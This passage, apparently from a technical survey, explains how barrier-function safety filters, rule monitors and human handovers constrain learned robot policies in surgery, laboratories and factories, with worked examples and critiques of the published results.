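where α is a positive constant, measured per second (and unrelated to the false-alarm rate α in conformal prediction). When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of fall. The general theory also allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh, but engineers often choose the linear one, as in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026).

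To apply this condition, engineers need a model of how the robot moves, usually of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the command, f describes how the state changes without one, and g describes the command's effect. At every instant, the filter takes the policy's command u_π and solves

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt. If the policy's command satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the constraint. The constraint is linear in u, so a computer can find this command within milliseconds. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this method for cars.

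Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the proof to a theorem Nagumo published in the 1940s, by which a system stays in a set if h is never decreasing at the set's boundary. The filter ensures this because at h = 0 its condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0. If the robot starts inside the set, h stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If noise pushes the robot slightly outside, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the filter requires h to rise.

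As with a Simplex switch, the proof holds for any policy but depends on correct measurements and an accurate model. It also assumes that a permitted command always exists.

The last assumption fails if h is a plain distance and the robot cannot brake instantly. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy that defines h as the smallest safety margin that would occur if a backup controller took over now. For the hospital delivery robot, which brakes at a rate a from speed v, h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the obstacle. The backup controller's command is then always permitted.

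### A tool five millimetres from forbidden tissue

Suppose h, the distance from a tool to forbidden tissue, is 5 millimetres and α is 2 per second. The filter caps the speed of approach at 2 × 5 = 10 millimetres per second. If the policy commands 30 millimetres per second towards the tissue and 20 sideways, the filter reduces the speed of approach to 10 and leaves the sideways speed at 20. The tool takes at least 0.35 seconds to come within 2.5 millimetres of the tissue, where the cap is 5 millimetres per second. After one second, the tool is still at least 0.68 millimetres away.

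Suppose the camera overestimates the distance by 3 millimetres, so the tool is really 2 millimetres away. The correct cap would be 4 millimetres per second, but the filter permits 10. If the policy keeps pushing forward, the tool reaches the tissue after 0.26 seconds at 6 millimetres per second and stops almost 3 millimetres inside it. The filter would log a positive h throughout.

An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 3 millimetres can subtract 3 millimetres from the measured distance, which restores the correct cap of 4 millimetres per second. However, when the measurement is right, the tool can then get no closer than 3 millimetres. This is acceptable for a vessel the surgeon wants to avoid, but not for one the robot is supposed to stitch.

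### A suturing system with two layers of protection

Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, combined a barrier filter with an ensemble of policies that returns control to the surgeon when the policies disagree. They worked in a simulator of the da Vinci surgical robot, where a program that knew the needle's exact position generated about 100 demonstrations of needle insertion. The policies learned from these demonstrations and take the endoscope image and the state of the arm as input. Each is a diffusion policy that refines random numbers into a plan of eight movements. The arm carries out the first four movements of the average plan. To detect disagreement, a statistical test compares the spread of the plans with the spread in ordinary runs.

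The filter is meant to protect the patient if this test misses a problem. It keeps the needle tip inside an ellipsoid around the points where the needle enters and leaves the tissue, so that the robot cannot yank the needle out and tear the wound. If D is the tip's offset from the centre and a, b and c are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes,

h = 1 − (D_x²/a² + D_y²/b² + D_z²/c²).

In one experiment the needle fell at step 8, but the test did not flag the change until step 30. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the arm and the practice tissue hid most of the needle, so the image changed little. The test reacted strongly to poor camera positions. It often did not flag tissue that moved before the needle went in. This was reasonable because the demonstrations had included many tissue positions and the policies coped well.

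None of this shows that the two layers work together. Empleo and colleagues displayed the alarms but let the policies continue. They tested the filter separately, on a recorded needle path, because the simulator could not adjust the arm's velocity more than about once a second. At that rate, the tool in the earlier example, moving at 10 millimetres per second, could end up 5 millimetres inside the tissue before its velocity was adjusted. On the recorded path, the filter kept h at or above zero where the policy's velocities would have taken the needle outside the ellipsoid.

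The guarantee holds only if the arm follows velocity commands quickly enough and outside disturbances stay below a known limit. Even then, disturbances can push the tip out of the ellipsoid into a somewhat larger region. Real da Vinci arms accept at least 100 commands a second, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cable slack is a bigger worry. Cables drive the instruments, but the position sensors sit at the motors, so slack can make the measured position wrong, with the same effect as the camera error above. Someone also has to draw the ellipsoid for each wound.

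### A filter that depends on a learned model

*SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents the Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, in which a neural network learns f and g from 100 demonstrations per task. Because the supervisor then contains a learned component, Hu and colleagues add two protections against its errors. They tighten the constraint to allow for the largest prediction errors measured during runs. They also use a second barrier function to keep the tool close to states that occurred in the demonstrations, where the model should be most accurate.

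The tests used four simulated tasks, with virtual no-go zones placed by hand in the robot's path as spheres or cylinders. The filter supervised a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by demonstrations), a diffusion policy trained by imitation, and a conventional path-following controller. The table shows results for the two learned policies with cylindrical zones, as percentages of 60 runs, first without the filter and then with it. A safe success is a task completed without a collision.

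| Task | Reinforcement learning: collisions | Reinforcement learning: safe successes | Diffusion policy: collisions | Diffusion policy: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a needle | 50 → 0 | 50 → 100 | 58 → 12 | 42 → 50 |
| Retrieving gauze | 72 → 0 | 12 → 68 | 75 → 18 | 13 → 20 |
| Picking up a needle | 98 → 0 | 0 → 87 | 100 → 5 | 0 → 12 |
| Moving a block between pegs | 57 → 0 | 32 → 65 | 100 → 10 | 0 → 65 |

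These are large improvements, and with reinforcement learning the filter also prevented every collision with the spherical zones. But the theorem behind the filter rules out collisions for any policy, so its conditions must have failed in the runs that still had collisions. The weakest condition is the error bound, because the next run can have a larger error than any past run. Staying near the demonstrations makes this less likely but not impossible.

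The bound also depends on which controller drives the arm. In needle reaching without the filter, the model's error in predicting velocity was about 270 times as large with the path-following controller as with the diffusion policy. Engineers who replace or retrain the policy would therefore have to remeasure the errors, which weakens one of the main attractions of a filter.

Hu and colleagues also tested the system on a da Vinci research robot picking up a needle and retrieving gauze. The reinforcement-learning policy entered the no-go zone in all 10 trials without the filter and in none of the 10 with it. This is good evidence that the filter works on hardware, but 10 trials without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 26 percent. In another demonstration, the path-following controller cut along a line in an artificial lung and steered around a spherical zone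 that represented a blood vessel.

### Robots that stop and never finish

When the filtered diffusion policy tried to pick up a needle past a cylinder, 83 percent of runs ended with neither a collision nor a success. Hu and colleagues do not break these runs down, but a filter can stop a robot permanently. If a needle lies directly behind a vessel and the policy commands a straight path to it, the filter removes the forward movement at the boundary. Any sideways movement would take the command further from the policy's, so the closest permitted command is to stand still.

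Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that such stopping points can attract the robot from nearby positions, even with simple equations of motion and one convex obstacle. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, proved that a filter of the kind described here creates these stopping points only on the boundary of the safe set, and that changing α or choosing a different h for the same set does not remove them. They also found that a filter can make a robot circle endlessly or drift away without limit, though suitable tuning can sometimes prevent this.

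Reis and colleagues proposed a modified optimisation that avoids stopping points on the boundary, and *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) shows how to remove them or confine them to a small region around the goal. But both methods rely on a function that measures progress towards the goal, and a policy trained by imitation does not supply one. Another fix is to relax the safety constraint when the robot gets stuck. According to *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024), this can let the robot leave the safe set if it is stuck on the boundary, which is where Mestres and colleagues locate the problem.

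*Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) describes the usual remedy as a navigation layer that plans a route around the obstacle before the filter acts. Engineers can also build the goal into the filter. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. It rarely got across with a filter that only avoided danger, but succeeded much more often with one that also kept a safe landing on the far side possible. In surgery, the surgeon can instead take over from a stuck robot, provided the robot does not stop with a needle halfway through tissue.

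### Conflicting limits, soft tissue and other kinds of harm

With several barrier functions, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Suppose a tool is 2 millimetres from a vessel on each side, and the patient's breathing moves both vessels towards it at 6 millimetres per second. With α = 2, each gap may close at no more than 4 millimetres per second, so the tool would have to move away from both vessels at 2 millimetres per second, which is impossible. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives conditions under which a permitted command exists. Engineers can check these conditions in advance if they know how the vessels will move, but they still need a fallback. Stopping is the obvious fallback for a factory arm, but here it would leave the tool between two closing vessels, and the only safe movement may be to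 withdraw along the tool's axis.

Soft tissue makes the first two assumptions of the proof doubtful as well. A vessel shifts when an instrument pulls on the surrounding tissue, so a zone drawn on a scan before surgery may soon be in the wrong place. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that under bounded disturbances the system stays in a slightly enlarged set. This result is useful for an arm with a little play in its joints, but nobody has a reliable bound for tissue. The learned model of Hu and colleagues does not help, because it predicts only the movement of the tool, and their no-go zones stay still. They plan to detect the zones from images, which would make the filter depend on a learned perception component.

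A barrier function can describe quantities other than distance. An engineer can limit a vial's tilt with h = 45° − tilt, and the filter for the jumping robot includes body tilt and contact force. The robot must be able to measure the quantity, and its commands must affect it predictably. A robot can pick up the wrong reagent while staying within every limit on position, tilt and force, so preventing that mistake takes other kinds of rules.

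### Speed and force limits in factories

Factories already restrict robots' movements near people with simpler rules. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person approaches. A common version, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, divides the workspace into zones for full speed, reduced speed and stopping. A finer version calculates the highest permitted speed towards the person from their distance d:

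v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

where v_h is the person's walking speed, a is the arm's deceleration, T is its reaction time and C is a margin for measurement error. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use 1.6 metres per second for v_h, 2.5 metres per second squared for a, 0.15 seconds for T and 0.25 metres for C. With these values, the arm may approach at 1.41 metres per second from 2 metres away and at 0.56 from 1 metre. It must stop at 0.49 metres.

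Power and force limiting takes a different approach: it permits contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure. Engineers convert a maximum force F into a speed limit, as in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025), using the effective masses of the arm, m_r, and the body part, m_h, and the body part's stiffness k:

v = F √((1/m_r + 1/m_h) / k).

The gripper manufacturer Robotiq gives 140 newtons as the limit for clamping a hand or finger. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms can hit a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre at up to about 0.68 metres per second before the force reaches that limit. People tolerate more force in a brief bump than when a hand is trapped.

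*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-2 makes the separation formula binding. The force and pressure limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, remain informative, not binding. Neither set of limits applies to surgery, because the standard excludes medical robots (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Force limits would be a poor fit anyway, since a needle needs very little force to do its work or cause damage. The same problem exists in factories. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot handling a knife should count as safe beside people.

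These conventional limits need no model of the task or knowledge of the policy, but they can be very restrictive. Parma and colleagues compared the separation formula with two barrier filters on a simulated arm that repeated a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds near recorded human movements. Their h is the smallest distance there would be between the arm and the person if the arm braked now, minus the margin C. They predict this distance from the person's measured speed and acceleration instead of assuming a constant approach.

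| Method | Laps completed | Points on the path reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier filter, free to leave the path | 994 | 62.9% |
| Barrier filter that slows down and limits detours | 789 | 92.9% |

With the filter that was free to leave the path, the arm completed the most laps but sometimes swerved into the operator's workspace. The conventional limit kept the arm exactly on its path, which makes its movements easier for a person nearby to predict.

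On a real arm, h fell below zero when a person moved quickly towards the robot. The arm braked and then backed away, but it could not reverse instantly, so it briefly kept approaching someone who was already too close. Parma and colleagues conclude that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", which is too strong given this result. They suggest a larger margin C, though that would slow the arm somewhat. In 0.0004 percent of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, the computer also failed to solve the optimisation in time, and the arm repeated its previous command for two milliseconds.

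A factory that kept the conventional speed limit alongside such a filter would lose much of the gain, because the stricter of the two limits would always apply. To get the full benefit, it would have to replace the conventional limit with the filter. The filter would then be a safety function, and the manufacturer would need evidence that the filter's cameras, predictions and solver together meet the required performance level.

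## Monitors that enforce written safety rules

A safety filter can keep a robot arm out of a forbidden region, but it cannot stop the arm from pouring acid into bleach. Laboratories and factories guard against such hazards with written rules. A rule monitor is a separate program that checks these rules while the robot works and can block or stop an action. Because the monitor is a short, conventional program, engineers can prove properties of it that they cannot prove of the policy it supervises. But these proofs assume that the monitor receives correct information, and some of that information often comes from a learned component.

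### From a sentence to a check

To turn the rule "never carry an open vessel tilted by more than 20 degrees" into a check, an engineer first lists the facts it depends on: whether the gripper is holding a vessel, whether the vessel is open, and its tilt angle θ. The robot can calculate θ from its joint angles, provided the vessel doesn't slip in the gripper. To determine whether the vessel is open, the robot needs a camera or a record of who last capped it.

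The engineer then states how these facts must relate over time:

always (held and open → θ ≤ 20°).

This formula also forbids pouring, so it needs an exception. If the exception applies whenever the policy signals that it is pouring, a faulty policy can disable the rule meant to constrain it. A safer exception requires the mouth of the vessel to be above a container meant to receive the liquid.

Next, the engineer compiles the formula into a program that runs in every control cycle. The tilt rule needs only a simple comparison. A rule about order, such as "do not heat the vial until its vent is open", also needs one stored bit to record whether the vent has opened. Rules that say only that something must "eventually" happen are of little use here, because the event could always happen later, so the monitor can never report a violation during a run.

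Finally, the engineer decides how the monitor should respond. Freezing the arm at 25 degrees would let the liquid keep running out, so the monitor should turn the vessel upright. It also has to act before the tilt reaches the limit. If the wrist turns at 60 degrees per second and the monitor checks 20 times a second, the tilt can grow by 3 degrees between checks, and by another 3 degrees if the wrist takes a tenth of a second to brake. The monitor should therefore step in at 14 degrees.

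### Translating laboratory rules automatically

Laboratories have many such rules, spread across manuals and chemical data sheets. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate these rules into a six-field format. The table shows one of their examples and how the tilt rule might fit the same fields.

| Field | "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite" | Tilt rule |
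|---|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility | Spill prevention |
| Substances or objects | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | Open vessels |
| Condition | The receiving container holds nothing incompatible | Tilt below 14 degrees |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix | Carry |
| Severity | High | High |
| Response | Block the action | Modify the action |

A conventional compiler then selects a matching check from a library, fills in the substances and limits, and rejects any rule it cannot handle. The language model does not run while the robot is moving, so people can review its translations beforehand.

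Yang and colleagues reworded 203 rules to produce 812 training examples. They tested the translator on rules from types of sources not included in its training data. It was fairly good at identifying the actions a rule covers, with an F1 score of 79.4 out of 100, but it reproduced the exact condition for only 23.1 percent of the rules. The second figure may understate its accuracy, because a condition can be right without matching the reference exactly.

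The main result is that training the language model used to build the monitors reduced unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 percent of simulated runs. This comparison did not include a robot without monitors. Monitors built by simple pattern matching had a rate of 34.2 percent, which was better than the rate for the language model before training.

In a replay of 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, monitors built from the trained translator's output caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios. With correct translations supplied by people, the monitors caught 54 and raised false alarms in 4 of the 30 safe scenarios. Even with correct translations, they missed 16 unsafe scenarios (23 percent) because the library had no suitable check, for example for reactions that generate heat.

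All the tests took place in simulation. In a pouring task designed to provoke accidents, the full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A filter on the arm's position and speed by itself reduced them to 0.9, so most of the improvement did not depend on the translated rules.

### Monitors with machine-checked proofs

A program can contain faults even when the rule it enforces was translated correctly. Rashid (2026) addresses this in *LeanSafeHRC* by writing a monitor in Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer check proofs. The proofs apply directly to the program that runs, not to a separate model of it. The monitor is meant for a robot that assembles parts beside a person, and it assigns each situation one of four risk levels.

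| Risk level | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody present, or the person is far enough away | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person within the stop distance, or contact force too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that the monitor always chooses an action permitted at the current risk level and never one more restrictive than necessary. The robot can continue unrestricted only if the level is "safe". In seven example scenarios, the monitor responded as intended.

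These guarantees are modest. The program assigns one action to each risk level, and the theorems mainly confirm that the assignments are consistent with the stated policy. The theorems hold for any thresholds, including absurd ones. If an engineer enters a stop distance of 0.5, meaning metres, but the sensor reports millimetres, the theorems still hold even though the robot makes a protective stop only when a person is within half a millimetre.

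Rashid leaves the thresholds to whoever installs the monitor and treats sensing as out of scope. The monitor checks each set of readings separately, so it does not account for how fast a person is approaching. It has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, took a single rule all the way to a physical robot, a wheeled vehicle for inspecting nuclear sites. They did not verify its navigation software. Instead they added a supervisor for the rule that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A software tool turned the rule into the formula

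always (too close → eventually stopped).

They then used a model checker, a program that explores every possible behaviour of another program, to prove that the supervisor satisfies a version of this formula. They also proved that the component relaying speed commands sends only zero speed after a stop request and otherwise forwards commands unchanged.

The written rule says the robot must stop "immediately", but the formula says "eventually" because the model checker cannot handle explicit time limits. A robot that stops only after hitting a wall would satisfy the formula. The supervisor also sends a stop command and then records that the robot has stopped, and the proof covers only that record, not whether the wheels have stopped.

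The second proof has a different gap. It covers a model of the relay component, but the robot runs a separate Python program that may not match the model. In the model, a stop lasts until a message cancels it, but Benjumea and colleagues say the Python program resumes when stop signals cease.

The rule itself may also be too weak. If this robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, like the hospital delivery robot in the earlier example, it cannot stop within 5 centimetres from speeds above 0.39 metres per second, even if it reacts instantly.

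In the laboratory, Benjumea and colleagues moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time, though they do not give the number of trials. The supervisor and the navigation software shared a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could have disabled both. The researchers acknowledge this and say a final version should separate the two systems.

### Checks before a robot chemist acts

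Laser scanners can detect walls and people, but not a puddle of solvent or a small vial on the floor. In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added checks for such hazards to a mobile robot that carries samples between laboratory instruments. They arranged the checks in a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that a program works through repeatedly.

While the robot drives, a camera monitors the 70 centimetres of floor in front of it and a sensor measures solvent vapour. Before the robot picks up or puts down samples, its arm moves to a fixed viewpoint to inspect the target. If an image classifier detects a hazard, a vision-language model identifies it. The robot then either continues or waits for a chemist's permission.

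In separate tests, the image classifier was right in 92 to 97 percent of trials, depending on the task, and the gas sensor in 88 to 90 percent. The classifier mostly failed on small transparent objects and on an uncapped vial in the farthest slot of a rack. The gas alarm threshold was the average reading from sealed vials of three solvents, and isopropanol readings often stayed below it even when the solvent had spilled or its vial was open.

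The combined system made no errors in 30 runs with a hazard and 30 without. The same robot without the checks failed in every run with a hazard. With only 30 hazard runs, the combined system's true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent. The checks made hazard-free tasks take 8 to 57 percent longer.

The vision-language model examines a scene only after another sensor has flagged it, so it can dismiss a false alarm but cannot catch a hazard that the other sensors missed. In the published driving procedure, it can even dismiss a gas alarm because the image looks safe, and the robot might then drive through vapour that has no visible source. Veeramani and colleagues did not formally verify the procedure. A model checker could have found this case, but only if someone had written the rule "never continue during a gas alarm".

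### Operating boundaries for an automated laboratory

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a single boundary around everything an automated laboratory may do. The laboratory's state x includes temperatures, pressures, positions, stocks of materials and progress through each procedure. It is within the boundary if

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i,

where each function cᵢ describes one limit. For a reactor that must not exceed 80 °C, the function is T − 80. Chemical incompatibilities and the required order of steps also become functions of this kind.

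Barrier functions, like those in safety filters, are meant to keep quantities such as temperature within their limits. For each command, the system first records the request, then locks the equipment, simulates the action and tests the simulated result against the limits. It carries out the action only if the simulated result passes, and then confirms the actual result.

In the main example in *Safe-SDL*, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike of 300 °C, so the system rejects the command, and the planner then suggests adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper calls this a documented intervention but does not name the reaction, and it leaves deployment results to future versions. Most of its evidence comes from other groups' systems that already contain parts of the scheme. One is the nuclear inspection robot. *Safe-SDL*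 says this robot was required to stop within a specified time, but Benjumea and colleagues proved no time limit.

The simulation step will probably be the hardest to get right. Predicting a runaway reaction requires data on how fast the reaction releases heat, which may not have been measured for a new reaction. *Safe-SDL* suggests conservative limits in such cases. These are sensible, but they restrict experiments on new reactions, which many of these laboratories exist to run.

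Some laboratories already enforce simpler operating rules in software. The system in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) will not start a series of experiments until a technician has completed the setup. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, it requires a person to intervene, and it stores the fault count so a restart cannot clear it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that made 465 tool calls while running a physical experiment. Automatic checks stopped or delayed some of them, including three requests to queue a sample that was already in the queue.

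Checks like these are dependable partly because the software already has the data they need, such as the contents of its own queue. It has no such record of what happens on the bench, where a robot given correct instructions can still leave a well empty. *AEGIS* (2026) therefore checks a liquid-handling robot's instructions and also monitors what the robot physically does.

### When the facts are wrong

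A monitor can apply its rule correctly and still fail to prevent harm if its input is wrong. If a camera mistakes an open vial for a closed one in 4 of 100 cases, the tilt monitor will not protect those four vials, even if its code has been proved correct.

Ambiguous measurements can also cause a monitor to make errors. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated synthesis that produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued as if the synthesis had succeeded. A monitor relying on that result would have applied its compatibility rules to the wrong substance.

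Vision-language models are an attractive source of facts because developers can ask them about a scene without first training them on thousands of labelled images. In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two small models on recorded images of a person in a laboratory. The models had to recognise whether the person was wearing a lab coat or whether their posture suggested an accident. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

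| Question | LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-Phi3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab coat: one yes-or-no question | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| Lab coat: "What is the person wearing?", then a keyword search | 84.0 | 95.0 |
| Lab coat: three questions combined | 83.0 | 97.5 |
| Accident: "Is the person prone?" | 59.0 | 78.0 |
| Accident: one question listing six postures | 68.0 | 50.0 |
| Accident: three questions combined | 88.0 | 97.0 |

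Rewording the question changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. The researchers chose their keywords after studying the models' replies, so the best figures may be somewhat optimistic. Even the best lab-coat check, which takes 3.65 seconds, would give about 25 wrong answers an hour if it ran continuously.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues also asked the models where to send three mobile robots during a simulated fire or accident. Without enough context, the models sometimes placed robots close to the fire. LLaVA-7B chose well in 37 of 40 trials when given a list with the unsafe locations already removed, but most of the safety decision had then already been made. The researchers conclude that these models cannot yet be trusted to make safety decisions autonomously, though they may be useful for alerting people.

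Larger models also have trouble recognising laboratory hazards. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 164 laboratory tasks, using images from a robot's cameras. Each model had to list the unsafe factors in a scene. Its score was the number of factors in both its list and the correct list, divided by the number in at least one of them. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 38.2 percent, while trained people scored 87.8 percent.

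Among the models, GPT-5.2 had the highest overall safety score, 53.7 compared with 87.3 for people. It found 70 percent of the unsafe factors, but fewer than half of the factors it listed were correct. A monitor that relied on it would miss many hazards and raise many false alarms. In the more dangerous scenarios, Gemini 3 Pro underestimated the risk 22.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for people.

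Multiple-choice tests can hide these weaknesses. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered 73.2 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their safety scores were 41.7 and 51.2. Sun and colleagues also found that models tended to overlook transparent glassware, which also caused trouble for the classifier in *PREVENT*. Stronger models released since the study appeared in March 2026 may do better, but anyone using one in a monitor should still test it on clear glass first.

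For the tilt rule, an engineer can avoid much of this problem by having the monitor treat every vessel as open unless a capping machine has recorded closing it and nothing has opened it since. The arm will then carry some closed vials more cautiously than necessary. A loose cap could still come off, so the machine should measure the tightening torque before recording the vial as closed.

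## Handing control to a surgeon, operator or chemist

A robot that cannot tell whether a vial is closed can stop and ask a chemist. A surgical robot can return control to the surgeon if a failure score rises mid-stitch. Developers often rely on such handovers for situations that their detectors, backup controllers and rules do not cover. But a handover only helps if the person has enough time to act and takes the alarm seriously.

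### How long a handover takes

Counting from the moment a failure begins, a handover prevents harm if

t_detect + t_alert + t_understand + t_takeover + t_stop < t_harm.

The terms on the left are the times needed to detect the failure, raise the alarm, understand the situation, take over the controls and stop the robot. The term on the right is the time until somebody gets hurt.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) measured how people respond when handed control, using the console of a da Vinci surgical robot converted into a driving simulator. Fifteen volunteers typed text messages outside the console while a simulated car drove itself. Then an alarm sounded, in some scenarios because the car was 3 seconds away from hitting a pedestrian. On average, the volunteers first moved the controls about 2.7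 seconds after the alarm.

If a surgical robot's policy fails and sends a needle towards a vessel 10 millimetres away at 5 millimetres per second, the needle reaches the vessel in 2 seconds.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | 1.0 s | Average delay of the surgical detector by Huang and colleagues |
| Raising the alarm | 0.1 s | Assumed |
| Understanding the situation and taking over | 2.7 s | Levendovics and colleagues |
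| Stopping the robot | 0.1 s | Assumed |
| Total | 3.9 s | |

By the time the robot stops, the needle has travelled 19.5 millimetres, nearly twice the distance to the vessel. The handover would be fast enough only if the needle moved slower than about 2.6 millimetres per second.

A surgeon who is already watching the needle would probably react faster than somebody typing a message, and might notice the failure before the detector does, but may still react too late. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four car manufacturers. That would bring the total to 2.3 seconds, which is too slow for this needle. In another 520 cases from the literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, and study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

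People also need time to regain control after they touch the controls. In the car simulator study *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. The second delay is harmless if the robot can wait safely, but not if a needle is in tissue that moves with the patient's breathing.

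Detection time also varies. Huang and colleagues' detector took an average of 0.07 seconds to detect that the robot had lost its grip on tissue, but 3.4 seconds when a needle had started in an unfamiliar position.

### What the person needs to know

In the driving experiment, quick reactions did not prevent collisions, as takeover times were almost the same with and without one. Understanding the situation did seem to matter. Levendovics and colleagues asked people afterwards what had caused the emergency and what was around the car. Participants' scores averaged 3.9 after scenarios without a collision and 2.8 after those with one. That difference could be due to chance, but in the last two of the four scenarios, higher scores clearly went with fewer collisions.

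False alarms also led to collisions, mostly with the kerb. There were more collisions in the scenario with a false alarm and an oncoming car than in the one where a pedestrian actually stepped into the road. A surgeon who grabs the controls after a false alarm might likewise spoil a stitch that was going well.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, recommends that a robot handing over control tell the person its current state and task, the detected hazard, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. For example, a laboratory arm might report that its grip on an open vial is slipping and that the chemist has 20 seconds to choose between setting the vial down and holding it still, which the chemist would have to work out if the arm only sounded a buzzer.

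### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs fail, and a detector catches 90 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It raises 9 true alarms and, in the 990 successful runs, about 50 false ones. Only 15 percent of the alarms are real, and one failure goes undetected. In general, if a fraction p of runs fail, the detector catches a fraction d of them and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

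pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

This share falls as the policy improves:

| Failed runs per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, developers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.9 percent for half the alarms to signal real failures. Conformal prediction can guarantee that rate, but it needs at least 109 successful runs to set the alarm threshold.

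People who hear mostly false alarms tend to respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch the alarms off. Hospitals know this well from bedside monitors and call it alarm fatigue. There is little direct evidence on how quickly it sets in with learned robots, but at 15 percent, staff would have good reason to doubt each alarm. Letting the robot respond to mild uncertainty by itself could reduce the number of alarms. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests that the robot slow down or look again, leaving the alarm for more serious cases.

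### Watching a robot that seldom fails

A supervisor who ignores the alarms has to notice failures by watching. According to studies that Levendovics and colleagues cite, people are poor at long periods of passive monitoring and usually trust automation too much. If 1 percent of runs fail and a surgeon supervises four runs a day, a failure occurs about once every 25 working days.

Attention already lapses in operating rooms where surgeons control the robot themselves. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes surgeons who become so immersed in the console that they lose track of the room, and bedside staff who disengage because the robot leaves them less to do. A learned policy would also leave the surgeon with less to do, so the surgeon might disengage too.

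People who step in do not always improve matters. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They tended to intervene when progress stalled. The human's action had a better expected outcome under a fully trained policy than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections. This measure compares single movements, so a takeover may still have helped overall. But a supervisor who waits for a stall would miss a robot moving smoothly towards the wrong vessel.

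In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened early, while more experienced operators waited until the robot had run into an obstacle. Experts were better at guiding it away from the problem. Waiting is sensible with a mobile robot that can back out of a dead end, but dangerous in surgery.

### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known recent test of a supervised surgical policy, conducted at Johns Hopkins University. A da Vinci robot performed part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders that had already been taken out of the animals and were new to the policy. The robot placed three clips on the bile duct and three on the artery, then cut between the clips. It completed all eight procedures without human intervention.

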